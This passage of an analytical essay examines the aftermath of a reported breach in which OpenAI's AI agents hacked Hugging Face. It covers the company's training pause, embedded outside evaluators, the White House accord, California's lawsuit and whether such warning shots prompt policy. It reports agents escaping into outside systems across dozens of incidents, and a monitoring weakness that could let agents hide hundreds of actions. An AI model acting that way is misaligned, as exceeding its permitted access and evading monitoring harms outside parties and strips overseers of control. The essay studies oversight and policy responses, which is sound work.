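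OpenAI was among the companies that, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. It still paused when its own agents were attacking or reaching outside systems. The race model helps to explain why. OpenAI would lose little ground by pausing for eleven days in a race that lasts for years, and another attack on an outside company could have done it more harm. It would find a six-month pause much harder.

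OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and described the repairs publicly on 23 October, three weeks after training had restarted. On 22 October, METR and another AI safety non-profit, Redwood Research, published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

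The pause ended quickly, but OpenAI kept tighter limits on internet access. The pause resembles a measure with running costs, which companies have a reason to drop, while the limits resemble equipment they have already paid for. Once OpenAI has rebuilt its systems to work without the internet, it may gain little from reconnecting them. Staff who find the limits inconvenient could still press for exceptions.

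### Evaluators inside the companies

In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

A link to the breach is plausible. Outside evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as on the model. For example, a company's monitoring might not cover every internal use, which testing the model alone could not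 reveal.

But companies were already giving evaluators more access before July. METR's joint assessment of four developers began in February, and the companies even let METR study the unedited reasoning of their internal models, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Amodei's essay was also about the speed of AI development, which the breach did not cause. Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Companies rarely agree on such sums in six days, so the talks probably began before the essay, though not necessarily before the breach.

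The breach may therefore have hastened a change already under way. It is less likely to have shaped the details, which were negotiated over months. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

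The two companies ended up with different terms. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with Apollo Research's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Team | six people | six people, for four months |
| Access | roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but not to customer data, model architecture or privileged legal material | selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
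| Talking to staff | part of employee-like access | approved staff; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo Research also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence before it can publish anything it learned from employees. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. The requirement protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it makes the most useful tips harder to use, because an employee's account may be the only evidence that someone skipped a test.

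Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise to give evaluators employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read its internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the breach. He called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

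In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the evaluators are credible. However, he notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord is much easier to satisfy than the pledge because it asks only for independent assessments of a company's controls.

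Anthropic has come closer to keeping its own promise, at least with METR, but its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider rights after that review.

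Both companies choose their own evaluators, which makes the evaluations a weaker check. In Bova's model, auditors stopped being careful if carelessness earned them more. An embedded evaluator that hopes for another contract has a similar reason to be lenient. In OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work. This work may well make the models safer, but the public learns less from it than it would from an audit. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

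The programmes are too new to show whether they will last. Transluce, a research organisation, is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and manipulation in a pilot of only six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo's four-month programme would end around March 2027. OpenAI will then have to decide whether to renew these agreements, after seeing what the evaluators wrote about it and perhaps when the public is paying less attention.

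### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The breach appears to have influenced the accord's wording. The signatories promise to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The White House commitments of 2023 asked companies to test what their models could do in cyberattacks, but not to stop the models from carrying them out.

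The accord also extended the promise to companies that had not reported incidents. Of the six signatories, Infosecurity Magazine names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as having disclosed incidents. Google, Nvidia and xAI may have signed because they feared similar failures, because the president asked them to, or because they wanted to avoid a law.

The last motive fits the model in which companies restrain themselves to pre-empt regulation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the White House endorsed self-policing amid growing calls for regulation. President Trump said the companies could monitor themselves without additional rules, and called the accord "morally binding". According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*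 (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and that some commentators doubt whether the controls are strict or clear enough.

The accord originally set no dates. On 3 December, officials met the signatories and announced several, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter.
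- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for its controls.
- By the same day, each company will "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But the auditor is due a month before the standards, so it may have to start work without knowing what to measure the company against. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, which gives the least careful company a reason to set them low.

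Anthropic and OpenAI had named outside evaluators by the time of the meeting, and both connect this work to the accord. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions that the company signed the accord and had earlier committed to stronger outside assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its programme supports the commitments it made under the accord.

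A company can name an evaluator without covering everything in the accord, which mentions biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity. SecureBio's review at Anthropic addresses biological and chemical threats. OpenAI's first four assignments concentrate on whether models follow their developers' intentions and whether its monitoring would detect failures to do so. Both companies would count as adopters in a tally of companies with an auditor, although their auditors are examining different things.

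### Investigations and lawsuits

Federal agencies and states can impose the penalties that the accord lacks if a company has broken an existing law. Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry was under way before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, although Baker Botts describes it as part of the enforcement pressure that followed the breaches. If Axios is right, the breach cannot have started the inquiry, but it may have given investigators more to ask about. Investigators are expected to demand documents and testimony from executives on possible unfair or deceptive practices.

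California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a clearer consequence of the Hugging Face breach. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he said the breach was one of 80 known incidents and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping. OpenAI said the lawsuit singled it out, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

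OpenAI announced its four evaluators on the same day as the lawsuit, but Transluce had published its agreement three days earlier, which suggests the programme was not a reply to the lawsuit. OpenAI had also been talking to Bonta's office, so it may have expected a lawsuit and considered that when it set the terms or the date.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. A court might count far more violations, but the order to change and the loss of profits could matter much more to a company of OpenAI's size.

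The lawsuit could also affect pledges. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. If a court agrees, a company could face a penalty for breaking a promise that no law required it to make. That is close to the arrangement that works in the commitment model. Companies might keep their promises more carefully, or make fewer of them. California's law on safety frameworks gives developers the same choice.

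The breach does not appear to have led to any new American law by early December. The task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. According to Baker Botts, the task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Its vice chair, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that keep out competitors.

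### Whether warning shots produce action

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI often hope for a warning shot, an accident that is alarming but not catastrophic. They expect it to persuade governments and companies that more caution is necessary. The breach of Hugging Face is a good test of that expectation because it was public, involved a leading company and came from the kind of autonomous behaviour that safety researchers had warned about.

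Earlier disasters outside AI give mixed support. In 1937, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the following year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Reformers had introduced a bill in 1933, so Congress already had a proposal to work from. By contrast, after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, the Senate rejected wider background checks on gun buyers four months later, though several states tightened their own laws.

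A near miss can also pass almost unnoticed. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators at first misunderstood what was happening. They recovered in time, but the lesson did not reach other plants. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the industry changed only after that accident.

These cases suggest that the response depends on whether somebody has a proposal ready and whether powerful people agree on the cause, as well as on the number of deaths. But three cases cannot establish a rule. Such comparisons also tend to overstate the power of warnings, because people forget many of the near misses that changed nothing.

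Sceptics argue that a warning shot persuades only people who are already prepared to interpret it. This could happen even if everybody reasons well. Suppose two officials each think there is a 20% chance that advanced AI agents are very hard to control. One thinks a breach like the one at Hugging Face is four times as likely if that is true, so the news raises her estimate to 50% and gives her a reason to support new rules. The other thinks careless security would produce such a breach just as often with agents that are easy to control, so his estimate stays at 20% and he has no such reason.

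Reactions to the breach largely fit this account. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump dismissed AI executives' concerns as hoaxes and a "sick conspiracy", and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a "distraction". Chinese state media portrayed calls for caution as a response to Chinese competition, though they also acknowledged that humans could lose control of AI. Bonta rejected "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blamed OpenAI's culture. Apollo Research, which had been preparing to do evaluations during development, saw the breach as a reason to give evaluators access at that stage.

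Yet people who disagreed about the danger sometimes supported the same measure. Bonta can want stronger safeguards without believing in rogue AI, and Huang said that labs should be accountable for damage done by their agents. Trump signed an accord with a clause against unintended hacking on the same day that he praised self-policing. A warning shot may therefore lead to action even while people disagree about what it meant, as long as several sides can accept the action for their own reasons.

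Some people may also have changed their position. Altman and Elon Musk, who have often clashed with Amodei, both supported his call to slow the most advanced AI development. This is weak evidence against the strongest form of the sceptics' claim, because neither had to give up much by agreeing, and Altman's promise became narrower when OpenAI turned it into contracts.

The breach seems to have helped proposals that were already well developed. METR had been testing internal models since February, and Apollo Research had been preparing for months to embed staff, so companies could hire both soon after they decided to. Supporters of binding federal rules faced a president who opposed such rules and companies ready to offer a voluntary alternative. The companies may also have chosen the least burdensome proposal. OpenAI has placed its tightest restrictions on conversations with its staff and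 their use in published reports, the parts of embedded evaluation most likely to reveal something embarrassing.
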